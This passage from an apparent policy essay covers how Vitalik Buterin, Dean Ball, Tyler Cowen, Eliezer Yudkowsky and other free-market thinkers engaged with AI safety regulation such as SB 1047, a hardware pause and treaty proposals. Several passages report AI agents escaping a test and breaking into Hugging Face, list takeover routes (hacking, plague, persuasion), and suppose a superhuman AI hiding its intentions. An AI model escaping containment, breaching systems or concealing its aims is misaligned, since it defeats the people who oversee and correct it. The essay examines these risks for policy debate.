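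The crypto press was friendly too, but it treated the essay as part of an existing dispute. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news outlet, presented the essay as a response to the fight at OpenAI, which the outlet described as a contest between effective altruists and the more free-market accelerationists. Unchained welcomed the return of a thoughtful figure to the headlines after the frauds of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been an ally of the altruists. Bankman-Fried's link to the altruists was a problem for anyone warning crypto investors about AI, and Buterin was one of the few people who could give that warning without reminding them of him.

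Both sides may have praised d/acc without changing their views. Buterin thought it might appeal to developers because it gave them something to build, while the AI safety movement mostly told them to stop. A developer could therefore accept the invitation to build and ignore the warning. A year later, Buterin (2025) reported in *d/acc* that some people called themselves d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE", and that others were excited about decentralised AI but paid too little attention to defence.

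Some investors did act on the defensive part. The 80,000 Hours interview came with an announcement for def/acc, a programme at Entrepreneur First, which backs start-ups. In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference, Devcon, held a day of talks on d/acc, and *d/acc closing panel* (2024) lists the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado as speakers beside Buterin. But people can found a company that makes air filters, or discuss such a company on stage, without supporting a law.

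Readers in the rationalist community answered the argument on its merits. One objected that Buterin's examples of technological harms later repaired with technology, such as smog and acid rain, were problems people had years to notice and correct, whereas a superintelligent AI might leave no time for a second attempt. Another doubted that AI would favour defence, arguing that it is easier to train a machine to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation. A third thought Buterin better placed than Eliezer Yudkowsky to reconcile the two camps, because accelerationists respected him and he shared many of their hopes.

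### His reading of SB 1047

Buterin replied to Musk's post about SB 1047 within a day. According to *イーロン・マスク氏とVitalik氏、米AI規制法案を支持*, a report by the Japanese cryptocurrency exchange bitbank, he liked that the bill had a separate category for critical harm, which clearly distinguished catastrophes from AI's other bad effects. He thought the bill's medium-term aim was to make safety testing compulsory and bar developers from releasing any model found to have abilities or behaviour that threatened the world.

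Putting mass casualties and comparable disasters in a separate category should appeal to someone who distrusts officials. A law against AI harms in general could expand to cover almost anything, while a law confined to those disasters gives the state little excuse to police, for example, what a chatbot says about politics.

Buterin's support for the bill was qualified. Coinspeaker's *Elon Musk Backs Controversial California AI Safety Bill amid Tech Industry Debate* (2024) reports that he called this the charitable reading and asked what evidence there was that the bill would restrict open weights. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that critics wanted to protect these models because start-ups, academics and people who want to run AI on their own machines rely on them.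 They matter even more to Buterin's audience because nobody can switch off a model that thousands of people have already copied.

His reservation was about how courts would interpret the bill. The Shib Daily's *Elon Musk and Vitalik Buterin Champion California’s AI Safety Bill* (2024) reports that he thought earlier versions could have restricted open-source models. He also noted that some people had said they wanted to ban open weights, and wondered whether a court might use the duty of "reasonable care" to do so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* partly answers this by explaining that reasonable care is the ordinary common-law standard and doesn't require a developer to prevent every harm. But judges would still have had to decide, without precedent, whether it is reasonable to release a powerful model that nobody can recall.

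Crypto outlets turned this careful reading into an endorsement. In their headlines, The Shib Daily had Buterin "champion" the bill and bitbank reported that he and Musk supported it. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were more exact. Their joint press release after the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), said only that Buterin and Musk had praised it.

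Accelerationists who opposed the bill don't seem to have softened. From the New World, an accelerationist newsletter, admitted that the amended penalties were better than jail, but still blamed the bill on "unscientific Doomer billionaires" and argued that the state should punish people who misuse AI rather than those who research it. The insult doesn't depend on a profit motive, so critics who say Musk wants to hurt OpenAI can still call Buterin a rich man with strange fears, even though they can't make a similar charge against him.

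A few people with views close to Buterin's did support the bill. Aidan McLau, who ran the start-up Topology AI and described himself as an accelerationist and a libertarian, compared it to seat belts and driving licences, which make it possible to allow cars. Justin Harvey, another founder, wrote that he hated regulation and doubted the government's competence, but thought the bill a reasonable first step if AI really would be the most powerful technology ever. Campaigners were hoping for converts like these, but neither man credited Buterin, and their reasons had to do with how little the bill demanded and how much was at stake.

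### Liability and a pause button for hardware

By January 2025 Buterin had become less satisfied with SB 1047. He still rejected the charge that it threatened open source, because he thought even Meta's Llama 3 had probably cost too little to be covered. But he now objected that the bill was too closely tailored to the AI of 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just trained a leading model, V3, for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million minimum. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 were also shifting costs from training to use, and the bill did not count the cost of use.

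SB 1047 had a serious defect, because regulators could not have lowered its dollar minimum as training became cheaper. Newsom had made a similar complaint in his veto message. Buterin also worried that armed forces were the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and that governments usually exempt their own military from safety rules, which Newsom had not mentioned.

The criticism that most impressed Buterin came from people who wanted more regulation. They argued that d/acc would be fine if the world had fifty years, but human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous work. Buterin conceded that his first essay had offered only vague appeals on this point, and set out what he would support if the danger was high and time was short.

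He began with legal liability. He noted that libertarian-leaning economists often prefer it because officials don't have to guess what the technology will look like. He thought users were the most natural people to hold responsible, since they decide what an AI does. This would also encourage companies to build tools that obey their users instead of machines that act alone. But some users are anonymous or have no money, so he was willing to extend liability to companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. As a general principle, he suggested a sort of tax on control, under which anyone who keeps control of a product must use part of that control to protect others.

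Buterin's most original suggestion was to make people liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose machines helped an AI make a virus would have to pay, which would give it a strong reason to secure them beforehand. Some readers will find this unfair because it punishes one of the victims. Liability of any kind is also limited as a protection against catastrophic risk, because no company has enough money to pay for millions of deaths and nobody can sue after extinction.

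If liability proved insufficient, Buterin would give the world a way to cut available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. Each industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that stopped the chip unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would apply to every chip at once, so nobody could quietly exempt a favoured company or army. The requirement would not apply to consumer laptops.

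If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, a 90% cut would set it back by about 3.3 years and a 99% cut by about 6.6. Buterin thought a year of emergency work could be worth a hundred years of complacency. But he saw the pause as a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years. The pause would give people time to work on defences against the three ways he expected an AI to take over: hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another.

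The design avoids favouritism, but it lets any one of the three bodies shut down the world's large AI data centres by withholding its signature. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, through a dispute or a technical fault, the chance of at least one shutdown a year would be 79%. The proposal is surprising from someone so wary of central control, and it would interfere with the industry far more than SB 1047. Buterin's audience could reasonably ask who would choose the three bodies and what those bodies might demand in return for a signature.

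### What Buterin had to gain

Buterin had about as little commercial motive for praising SB 1047 as any technology founder who did so. The bill would not have hurt Ethereum's competitors or required anyone to buy its currency. In the earlier Bayes example, a libertarian with nothing to gain was far more persuasive than one who might profit. By that reasoning, Buterin's name should have helped campaigners much more than Musk's.

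He has more of a stake in his d/acc programme. He wrote in 2025 that crypto users would be natural early customers for defensive technology, and that better hardware and software security would protect Ethereum as well as civilisation. He also suggested that the weekly signatures could come with proof of publication on a blockchain. His answer to AI involves a good deal of what his own industry makes, which may look self-interested, but it also includes vaccines and clean air, and he believed in cryptography long before he wrote about AI risk.

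Buterin had little to gain, but his view of the bill had limited influence, partly because he had hedged it, which made it weaker evidence than an endorsement. It was also less surprising than Musk's critics might suppose, because readers of the 2023 essay already knew that he feared superintelligence and would accept some intervention. And he gave his opinion in a reply to Musk, so people who learned of it usually learned of Musk's too. Coinspeaker, for example, reported it in the last paragraph of an article about Musk.

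### The Shiba Inu gift and the break of 2026

Buterin's largest contribution to AI safety was partly an accident. Developers of new cryptocurrencies often sent him large amounts of their coins for publicity. The anonymous creator of Shiba Inu did the same, and in 2021 the coin's price soared. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026) puts the value at more than $1 billion. By Buterin's account, half of the coins he had left went to the Future of Life Institute, two years before it published the pause letter. He also gave coins to CryptoRelief, a fund that initially responded to the Covid emergency in India.

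Nobody knew how much of this paper wealth a charity could turn into cash, since selling so many coins at once might have crashed their price. The institute cashed out about $500 million, according to Buterin. BlockEden.xyz (2026), a blockchain company's blog, reports that this was twenty to fifty times what he had expected, which implies an expected gift of about $10 million to $25 million. MEXC attributes the $500 million to the institute and CryptoRelief together, in which case the institute received less. In either case, Buterin had made the institute rich without intending to.

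On 13 March 2026 he distanced himself on X from the institute's turn towards political campaigning. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) reports his complaint that it had moved a long way from the technical plan it first showed him. He feared that large political campaigns could lead to "authoritarian and fragile" results, and MEXC adds that he expected aggressive campaigning to provoke a backlash. As an alternative, he pointed to about $40 million of his own funding for secure hardware, equal to 8% of what he says the institute raised from his coins.

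Buterin still believed in the danger. His first essay had already warned that rules meant to prevent extinction could lead to permanent totalitarian control, and he had praised SB 1047 while worrying about how courts might use it. He may even be closer to the institute's aims than to those of its opponents, since he suggested in 2023 that a ban on the most advanced research might be popular. Bitcoinist's sympathetic *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* noted that he had described both similarities and differences between his approach and the institute's.

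Buterin's praise for the bill was valuable to campaigners because it came from an unlikely supporter. By the same reasoning, his later criticism of them should be unusually persuasive to free-market readers, since few would have expected it from a man who fears extinction and whose gift had made one of the main campaign groups rich.

The crypto press seems to have welcomed Buterin's move away from AI safety campaigns. BlockEden.xyz wrote of "aggressive political lobbying" in its own voice, and Bitcoinist's headline used the word "authoritarian" and suggested that a gift had backfired. Both outlets serve readers who already dislike regulators, and nobody measured whether those readers changed their minds about AI. Still, Buterin was now the main subject of headlines, whereas many of the same readers had seen his careful case for testing dangerous models only as a brief mention in coverage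 of Musk. Part of the difference may be that a lost fortune makes a better story than a California bill.

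## Dean Ball, an opponent of SB 1047 who came to support catastrophic-risk rules

Dean Ball moved closer to the campaigners while Buterin was distancing himself from them. In 2024 Ball was one of SB 1047's sharpest free-market critics, but by the spring of 2026 he wanted the state to help manage catastrophic risk. He did not join an AI company until July 2026. According to Ball's *Biography*, he began his writing career at the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University known for free-market economics. His readers include economists and analysts who write about regulation for a living.

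### His case against SB 1047

Shortly before the final votes in 2024, Ball predicted in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the bill would gradually end open-source AI at the frontier. He expected developers to hesitate to release a powerful model for download if the law could hold them responsible for crimes that strangers committed with it. He also expected the state's safety guidelines to include requirements that no open-source developer could meet.

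Much of the article was about the people behind the bill. Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had drafted it "in all but name" and had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism. He traced Wiener's links with effective altruists back to campaigns for more housing. He also argued that people who help write a regulation are well placed to get jobs enforcing it, and he cited Hendrycks's stake in a start-up as a conflict of interest. Like Andreessen a year earlier, he treated the "Baptists", who sincerely believe in regulation, as "bootleggers", who profit from it. Some readers later suspected Ball of serving hidden interests too.

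Ball welcomed the veto the next day in *What Comes After SB 1047?*, a post in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He complained that the bill had included several large measures that hardly anyone had discussed, such as a duty on data centres to identify their customers. But he also feared what might replace it. California already required would-be contractors to document every use of generative AI, and he thought lawmakers could easily extend such paperwork to the whole economy.

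In this post, he proposed separate, smaller measures on audits, whistle-blowers and transparency. He phrased all three as questions and did not promise to support any of them, though he expected that serious work on any one would produce something sensible. He also admitted that the AI safety movement had seen the future coming before he did. He was open to narrower rules within a day of the veto, so his later support for some rules was less of a reversal than it looks.

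Not all his readers shared his goodwill. One commented that people who think they are saving humanity will excuse exaggeration and even the occasional lie, and concluded that "doomers are dangerous". Another argued, more persuasively, that engineers can set rules for bridges because they have good models of how bridges collapse, but nobody has a comparable model of how AI would replace us.

### Private regulators that compete

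In April 2025, Ball proposed his own system in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). He first explained why he was dissatisfied with the alternatives, including the two that libertarians usually prefer to a regulator.

Ball argued against punishing only the people who misuse AI and leaving its developers alone. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, he said, the police would have 10,000 cases, while the developer might have little reason to prevent the next 10,000. He also argued against letting victims sue the developer. He compared AI to the telephone network, since people who lose money to telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. He also imagined a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. He argued that if the law made the seller liable for everything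 the drinkers ever did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long.

Ball's comparison with telephones is weaker than he suggests, because developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, while a phone company can't build that kind of refusal into its lines. His own list of safeguards includes monitoring for such requests. His practical objections are stronger. He reported that only about half the money American courts award in injury cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal vaccine-injury scheme. He also objected that judges and juries with no knowledge of AI would end up writing the first safety standards.

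Ball also opposed a central agency. He thought the companies it regulated might capture it, but he was at least as worried that doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby it to hold back AI products that competed with them. He asked why people who believe in competition accept a monopoly on regulation. For an answer, he drew on *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had summarised Buterin's polls.

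His own system would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private standards bodies. Each body must have technical and legal expertise and be independent of the AI industry.
2. A developer that wants to take part chooses one of these bodies. The body certifies that the developer meets its safety and security standards, and audits it every year.
3. Certification protects the developer from tort claims, meaning lawsuits over injury or lost property, when other people cause the harm by misusing its models.
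4. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body finds that it has broken the standards.
5. The commission regularly reviews each private body and can withdraw its licence, for example if it ignores violations.

A developer can decline certification and remain open to lawsuits. Certification doesn't shield a developer from civil rights or consumer protection laws, or from liability for harm caused by its own use of a model. Ball's example of such harm was a model that escapes from its developer's secure environment and injures outsiders. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Certification under Ball's plan would not have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the break-in.

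With SB 813, California has since made a similar idea law.

### Objections to the proposal

If developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the laxest one. Ball answered that when the commission withdraws a body's licence, every developer that body certified loses its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Careful companies would therefore avoid a body with a bad reputation.

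Whether this works depends on the commission's willingness to impose the penalty. Suppose a lax body saves a developer $20 million a year in compliance costs, and the legal protection is worth $500 million to the developer. Moving to the lax body pays as long as the chance of losing the protection is below 4% a year. The commission would find it hardest to act when most of the industry had joined one body, because it would have to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Ball called the penalty a blunt instrument and meant it only for serious misconduct.

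He also admitted that the private bodies would need staff who understand frontier AI, many of whom would come from the companies they were supposed to check and might still own stock in them. He suggested making staff sell that stock, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and limiting the proportion of staff they could make up. To stop the commission from gradually taking on more subjects, he would deny it any broad power to make rules and bar it by statute from considering anything except the relevant harms.

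Some people will object to protecting a company from lawsuits after a terrorist has used its model to kill thousands. Ball was willing to limit the protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Above that limit, courts could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless victims showed otherwise, or the protection could end. The plan would then mostly protect companies from ordinary claims, and the courts, which Ball distrusted, would still handle the largest disasters.

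Ball's remarks on funding might also trouble a free-market reader. He expected philanthropists to have plenty of interest in funding private governance bodies, though in 2024 he had treated a philanthropist's grants to the Center for AI Safety as a reason for suspicion.

### In the White House

Ball joined the government at about the time the paper appeared. He was a senior adviser on AI and other new technologies in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and he describes himself as the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him that September, said he spent five months in the job. He probably started in March or April, since he had left by 14 August, when he discussed the job as a former adviser on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025).

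In the same year he supported SB 53, the milder law that followed SB 1047. New "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, had impressed him. The bill also mainly required developers to disclose information, which was much closer to what he had asked for after the veto. These two changes are enough to explain his support without assuming that an unexpected messenger persuaded him.

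In the interview, Ball said there was at least an 80% chance of superintelligence within 20 years. He thought AI was unlikely to turn against humanity, but he took misuse seriously and mocked the idea that existing law was enough because "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic".

### Four reasons for rules on catastrophic risk

Ball explained his position in the spring of 2026 in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in Hyperdimensional. Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, which Ball regards as a tragic necessity. He calls himself a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy, with a conservative's dislike of grand plans. He opposes nearly all AI regulation, including laws against algorithmic discrimination and misinformation, but makes one exception, for catastrophic risk. He defines this as extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing AI. The usual definition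 also covers loss of control over AI.

He gave four reasons for the exception:

1. Catastrophes are very bad, and the world would be better with less death and destruction in it.
2. National defence is one of the main reasons for having a state at all, so even someone who wants a minimal state should expect it to deal with threats on this scale.
3. Companies have too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they are worth. Ball imagined an attacker using one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic was worth $800 billion.
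4. The state will step in anyway once AI models can serve as weapons, so people who distrust it should define and limit its role first.

The argument about companies' incentives is ordinary economics that a free-market reader can check. In Ball's example, Anthropic could lose at most 16% of what the attack cost everyone. If the chance of such an attack were one in a thousand each year, the expected damage would be $5 billion a year, but Anthropic's expected loss would be only $800 million. Anthropic would therefore lose money on a precaution that removed the risk for $2 billion a year, even though the public would gain far more than that. Ball exaggerates when he says there is "little incentive" to avoid the disaster, since shareholders would pay a good deal to keep $800 billion, though much less than the precaution is worth to everyone.

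The same arithmetic is a problem for his 2025 plan. Fully protecting companies from misuse claims would remove even the 16%, except in cases of gross negligence or worse. The private bodies' standards would then have to make up for the lost incentive.

Ball thought the last reason might be the most important. He feared that national security officials would panic when they understood what frontier AI could do, take control of it and keep it from the public. He saw an early sign of this in a recent fight between the Department of War and Anthropic. He thought a government monopoly on advanced AI would be an unprecedented tool of tyranny and would deprive everyone else of the technology's benefits. He complained that most libertarians who share this fear respond by denying that the risks exist, which at best delays a government takeover a little.

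Readers can accept this argument without believing that AI is dangerous, as long as they believe officials will think so. But it works only if narrow rules reduce the chance of a government takeover by more than they increase the chance that the rules keep growing. Ball didn't estimate either effect, and he had told 80,000 Hours a few months earlier that regulation tends to lock societies into whatever path they first choose. A libertarian could accept everything he says about panicking officials and still prefer to have no rules that those officials could expand.

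### Doubts about extinction

Ball rejects pauses and bans on AI development, and he doubts that AI will kill everyone. When Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, asked him why in the comments on the essay, Ball gave several reasons in Hyperdimensional. He said researchers had made more progress in getting AI to do what people intend than many of them would have predicted ten years earlier. He also argued that a single all-knowing AI is less likely because knowledge is scattered across the world and its owners will guard it. A chipmaker, for example, will insist that its AI agents share nothing with competitors. And he thought greater intelligence was extremely, but not infinitely, useful for solving practical problems. Biology was an exception. He found it plausible that an AI could design a biological weapon able to wipe out humanity, though he supported strong biosecurity measures anyway.

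The point about scattered knowledge is a reasonable argument against one AI that knows everything. It is less reassuring about large numbers of agents that pool what they find, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did in July 2026. Ball had joined OpenAI by then. In August he cited the incident in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball 2026) and wrote that people must also be open to risks that do not begin with malicious humans, which he had left out of his definition in the spring. He still wanted any collective action to be as narrow and modest as possible, but he now added that decentralisation would not solve every problem.

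### Tyler Cowen's "perpetual interference"

Ball ended his argument with a phrase from Tyler Cowen, a George Mason University economist and one of the best-known writers among free-market readers. The phrase comes from Marginal Revolution (2026), the blog Cowen writes with a colleague, where he warned in March that if the federal government felt it had no say over AI, it would "lunge and take over the whole thing". Cowen therefore wanted "sustainable methods of perpetual interference", which should be of some real use for safety and give governments some control, and the feeling of control, without giving them too much.

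Cowen was now recommending permanent government interference, but in 2023 he had sounded very different. For Our Posterity, Leopold Aschenbrenner's blog, divided the debate between people who wanted to shut AI down and people who wanted to "just go for it", and placed Cowen surprisingly near the second group. Cowen had asked those who feared AI to reason from history instead of relying on "nine-part arguments". This is an opponent's summary, so it may make him sound more carefree than he was.

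Cowen seems to have changed his mind about policy more than about AI. In September 2026 the journalist Matthew Yglesias (2026) reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that Cowen had been challenging people worried about AI to make predictions that investors could bet on. Yglesias answered that these people had mostly advised buying shares such as Nvidia, because they expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes deadly. Cowen would probably not have kept up the challenge if he had come to share their fears. He presumably accepts some risk, since he asked for measures that help with safety, but his stated reason for interference was the danger of a government takeover.

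Ball can't take much credit for this, because Cowen made his remark before Ball's essay appeared. The two men knew each other, and Ball had been a fellow at Mercatus and thanked Cowen in his 2025 paper. Either could have got the argument from the other, or both could have reached it by watching the same events. Cowen later helped Ball by pointing other economists to the essay.

### How free-market readers answered him

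One of those economists, the libertarian Arnold Kling, responded in *AI Links, 5/12/2026*. Kling (2026) quoted Ball's case for private institutions between the state and the AI companies, then objected that catastrophic risks come from bad humans. He accepted that AI may make such people more capable, but would not call that a catastrophic risk from AI. Ball had defined the risk as human misuse, so they disagreed less about the danger than about where to act against it. Kling did not question Ball's motives.

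Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) discussed a recent post by Ball, probably the same essay, in similar terms. The blog specialises in law and economics, and its readers tend to be wary of regulation. The post treated it as obvious that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and called the possible dangers in cyberattacks and biosecurity hard to dismiss. It asked whether a proposed rule addresses the risk where it arises or just gives policymakers a large hammer. Ball would presumably accept this test. The post isn't evidence that he persuaded the blog, since a law-and-economics writer could have held the same view before reading him.

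Ball reported a harsher reception elsewhere. He wrote that nobody needed "byzantine theories" that he was secretly pursuing regulatory capture or was a "closet Democrat" or "closet EA". He didn't name anyone who held these theories, so it is hard to judge how common they were.

One commenter on the essay made a version of the capture charge, arguing that AI makes dangerous information only slightly easier to get, that Anthropic wants to control access to it, and that Ball's modest rules would serve Anthropic by suppressing cheaper open models. He accused Ball of helping Anthropic, but not of being paid by it. He also said he might be more sympathetic to rules that did not amount to a ban on open models.

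Ball had already partly met that condition. In his 2025 paper, he judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed their added risks for the time being, and he suggested that they could have a private body with standards of their own. He also opposed liability for misuse, partly because it would fall hardest on open models, whose developers can't stop users from removing the safeguards. What he proposed doesn't fit the charge that his rules were designed to outlaw open models, though Anthropic might still gain from them in other ways.

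Other commenters were friendlier. One strongly agreed but thought investors and insurers, by rewarding safe companies, would improve conduct more than a statute could. He also worried that a White House plan to review models before release might turn into full control. Another liked the essay but doubted that any government would act usefully before a disaster. People who subscribe to Ball's newsletter and comment on it are hardly typical libertarians, but their replies show that some readers who shared his fear of the state were sympathetic to his case for some state involvement.

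Ball got a more serious response than Musk had. He explained his reasons at length, which gave critics arguments to answer, and he appealed to his readers' existing fear of government. He also had no job at an AI company that critics could hold against him.

### The move to OpenAI

That changed within weeks, when Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Ball would lead a new team called Strategic Futures and help shape the company's frontier AI policy and internal governance. Ball said he wanted to influence a new kind of institution while it was still taking shape. In *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*, Cristian Dina (2026) wrote that OpenAI was recruiting "for the rules as hard as for the research". He gave Ball's starting date as 6 July and saw the appointment as part of the company's preparations to go public.

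Ball published his proposal for protection from lawsuits over misuse 14 months before OpenAI announced his appointment, and the free-market replies to his essay also predate the news. Such protection would be valuable to OpenAI, so it is now easy to call Ball a bootlegger. But the job is a much better reason to be suspicious of what he writes from now on than to reinterpret what he wrote earlier.

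Ball's political allies accepted his move to OpenAI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) called it good news for American leadership and announced that he would keep a role at the think tank. The hostility came from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government. In August, its *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) named him as a villain and listed his industry and government ties.

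In his new job, Ball has kept making the argument about panicking officials. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that in an October lecture at Harvard he predicted worse cyber incidents and said he expected governments to build much of frontier AI governance "in a state of crisis". If he is right, libertarians have little time to agree on the limited role for the state that he wants them to propose.

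## Libertarians of the rationalist community who asked for government action

Dean Ball wanted narrow rules because he feared what governments would do in a panic. Eliezer Yudkowsky also distrusts governments, but he fears AI more. He wants states to ban the development of more capable AI worldwide and, if necessary, enforce the ban with missiles. He is the clearest example of a libertarian in the rationalist community asking for state action, though free-market readers outside the community seldom seem to have thought of him as a libertarian.

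### What they say about their own politics

In 2011, Yudkowsky called himself "a very small-'l' libertarian" in Cato Unbound, an online magazine of the Cato Institute. He also called himself a minarchist, meaning someone who wants the state to do very little. His reasons were practical. He thought a bright idea such as government mortgage guarantees would go wrong, or have side effects that outweighed the benefits, about 90% of the time. He wrote that he would stop being a libertarian if he found himself in a world where governments usually achieved their aims without such side effects.

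By 2023 his warnings about AI surprised nobody, but his call for a moratorium that year was surprising because he had publicly identified as a libertarian in 2011. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he still counted himself among the "old-school classical Heinlein liberaltarians", a reference to the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein. He also admitted that some politicians had proved far more sensible than the angry libertarian books of his youth had led him to expect.

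Scott Alexander is harder to classify. He wrote a long attack on libertarianism in about 2012. When he republished it as *The Non-Libertarian FAQ* (2017), he said it no longer completely reflected his views, though he didn't think any of it was outright false. He has also described his position as sort of like left-libertarianism. Zvi Mowshowitz argues about policy almost daily, but he hasn't stated his own politics as clearly in public, so it is safer not to count him as a libertarian. Most people in the community who work on AI policy are probably liberal or apolitical.

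### From a state bill to a world treaty

Alexander and Mowshowitz both supported SB 1047. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson also backed the bill in his post *In Support of SB 1047*, which recommended Mowshowitz's many posts in favour of it. But he added that someone with Yudkowsky's fears might think the bill as useful as tissue paper in front of a tank. He thought it would help most if the dangers grew slowly enough for governments to respond.

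In Time magazine in March 2023, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable models. His 2026 version of the proposal is a treaty under which countries would gather the expensive chips used for AI into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a country built an unmonitored data centre, the others would tell it to shut the site down and, if diplomacy failed, destroy the site with conventional weapons. He would apply this even to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.

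Yudkowsky justified the treaty with a rule that many libertarians could accept. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, the matter is between them and the company. If it might kill bystanders, as cigarette smoke can, cities or countries can try different laws and people can choose where to live. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, governments have to negotiate. He put superintelligent AI in the last group because it could kill people from a data centre in any country. For the same reason, he saw little value in a local ban, since shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the victims but only slightly delay everyone's death.

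Yudkowsky acknowledged that a treaty would be coercive. He began the essay with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all taxes ultimately depend on a gun, then argued that it matters whether people can predict the state's violence and avoid it by obeying the law. A libertarian may reply that a tyrant's laws can also be predictable. Yudkowsky conceded that lawful force can be terribly unjust, so he still needed to show that the danger from AI was great enough to justify using force.

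### Why a libertarian might want delay

Some libertarians oppose regulation because it violates people's rights, whatever its results. Others, like Yudkowsky in 2011, oppose it because it usually does more harm than good. It makes research and business more expensive, which slows technical progress and economic growth. Libertarians on LessWrong have pointed out that this second objection applies only where progress is good. If you expect a particular technology to kill everyone within a decade or two, you want it to slow down, so you have a reason to ask for regulation that would delay it.

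This argument doesn't require faith in officials. A libertarian can expect government tests to miss a dangerous superintelligence and politicians to have no idea what values an AI should have. He hopes only that the rules will give researchers time to learn how to control such a system. The objection that governments spoil whatever they touch doesn't answer him, because he is counting on regulation to hold back AI development, as it often holds back other industries. A better objection is that governments might do damage in some other way, for example by pouring money into a military AI project.

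Time is also useful only if researchers can use it. If the world had stopped making computer chips for a year in 2003, people working on AI safety would have gained almost nothing, because the systems they needed to study did not exist. A ban on large training runs has a similar drawback, because researchers can't test their ideas on models that nobody has trained. Meanwhile, companies can keep improving their methods, stockpile chips and start much larger runs on the day the ban ends. Someone who wants delay for the sake of research may therefore prefer to let companies train a model but make them wait before releasing it. This argument counts against a short pause like the one in the 2023 letter, but has less force against Yudkowsky's moratorium, which has no end date.

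Libertarians face a more serious difficulty. Suppose someone thinks that without government action, superintelligence will arrive in ten years, with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of a good future led by the head of a technology company. He thinks government action would delay it to twenty years and double the chance that somebody can control it, to 20%. But if somebody can control it, he expects a 75% chance of dictatorship. Government action would therefore lower the chance of a good future from 10% to 5% (20% × 25%).

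| Outcome | Without government action | With government action |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 90% | 80% |
| Dictatorship | 0% | 15% |
| Good future | 10% | 5% |

In this example, government action makes extinction less likely but halves the chance of a good future. Whether a libertarian should support it depends on how bad he thinks the dictatorship would be. If he considers it no better than extinction, he should oppose the action unless the chance of dictatorship is below 50%. If he thinks it would be more than a third as good as the good future, he should support the action even when that chance is 75%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a libertarian who fears extinction from AI can still reasonably oppose regulation. Vitalik Buterin had the same worry about "authoritarian" outcomes when he distanced himself from the Future of Life Institute.

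### Objections from other free-market thinkers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote on the same blog as Yudkowsky before LessWrong existed, and debated him about AI in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely, because innovation usually comes from many small advances spread across many firms, and no single team gets far ahead. If he is right, problems will appear first in minor forms, giving owners, customers and courts time to deal with them. Yudkowsky answered in 2026 that a superhuman AI might hide its intentions until it was ready to act, so people could not rely on learning from small failures.

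Hanson's own remedy was legal liability. In 2023 he proposed that when an AI caused harm, courts multiply the damages for each of several warning signs that had contributed to it, such as the AI improving itself, deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. If each sign doubled the damages, four signs would multiply them by sixteen. Companies would then have a strong reason to avoid those features long before they caused a disaster.

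Some people in the rationalist community would in principle make AI companies pay the public in advance for the risk of extinction, because nobody could sue afterwards. On this view, risking other people's lives without being able to compensate them is a kind of theft, so libertarians can object to it without making an exception to their principles. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, have put the chance that AI will kill everyone by 2100 at 0.38%. If the world is worth 20 years of its output, or about $2,000 trillion, a fair price for that risk is $7.6 trillion, or about $99 billion a year if the industry spreads the payments over 77 years. At a 50% risk, the companies would owe about $13 trillion a year and would have to stop, so for someone as frightened as Yudkowsky, the charge would have much the same effect as a ban.

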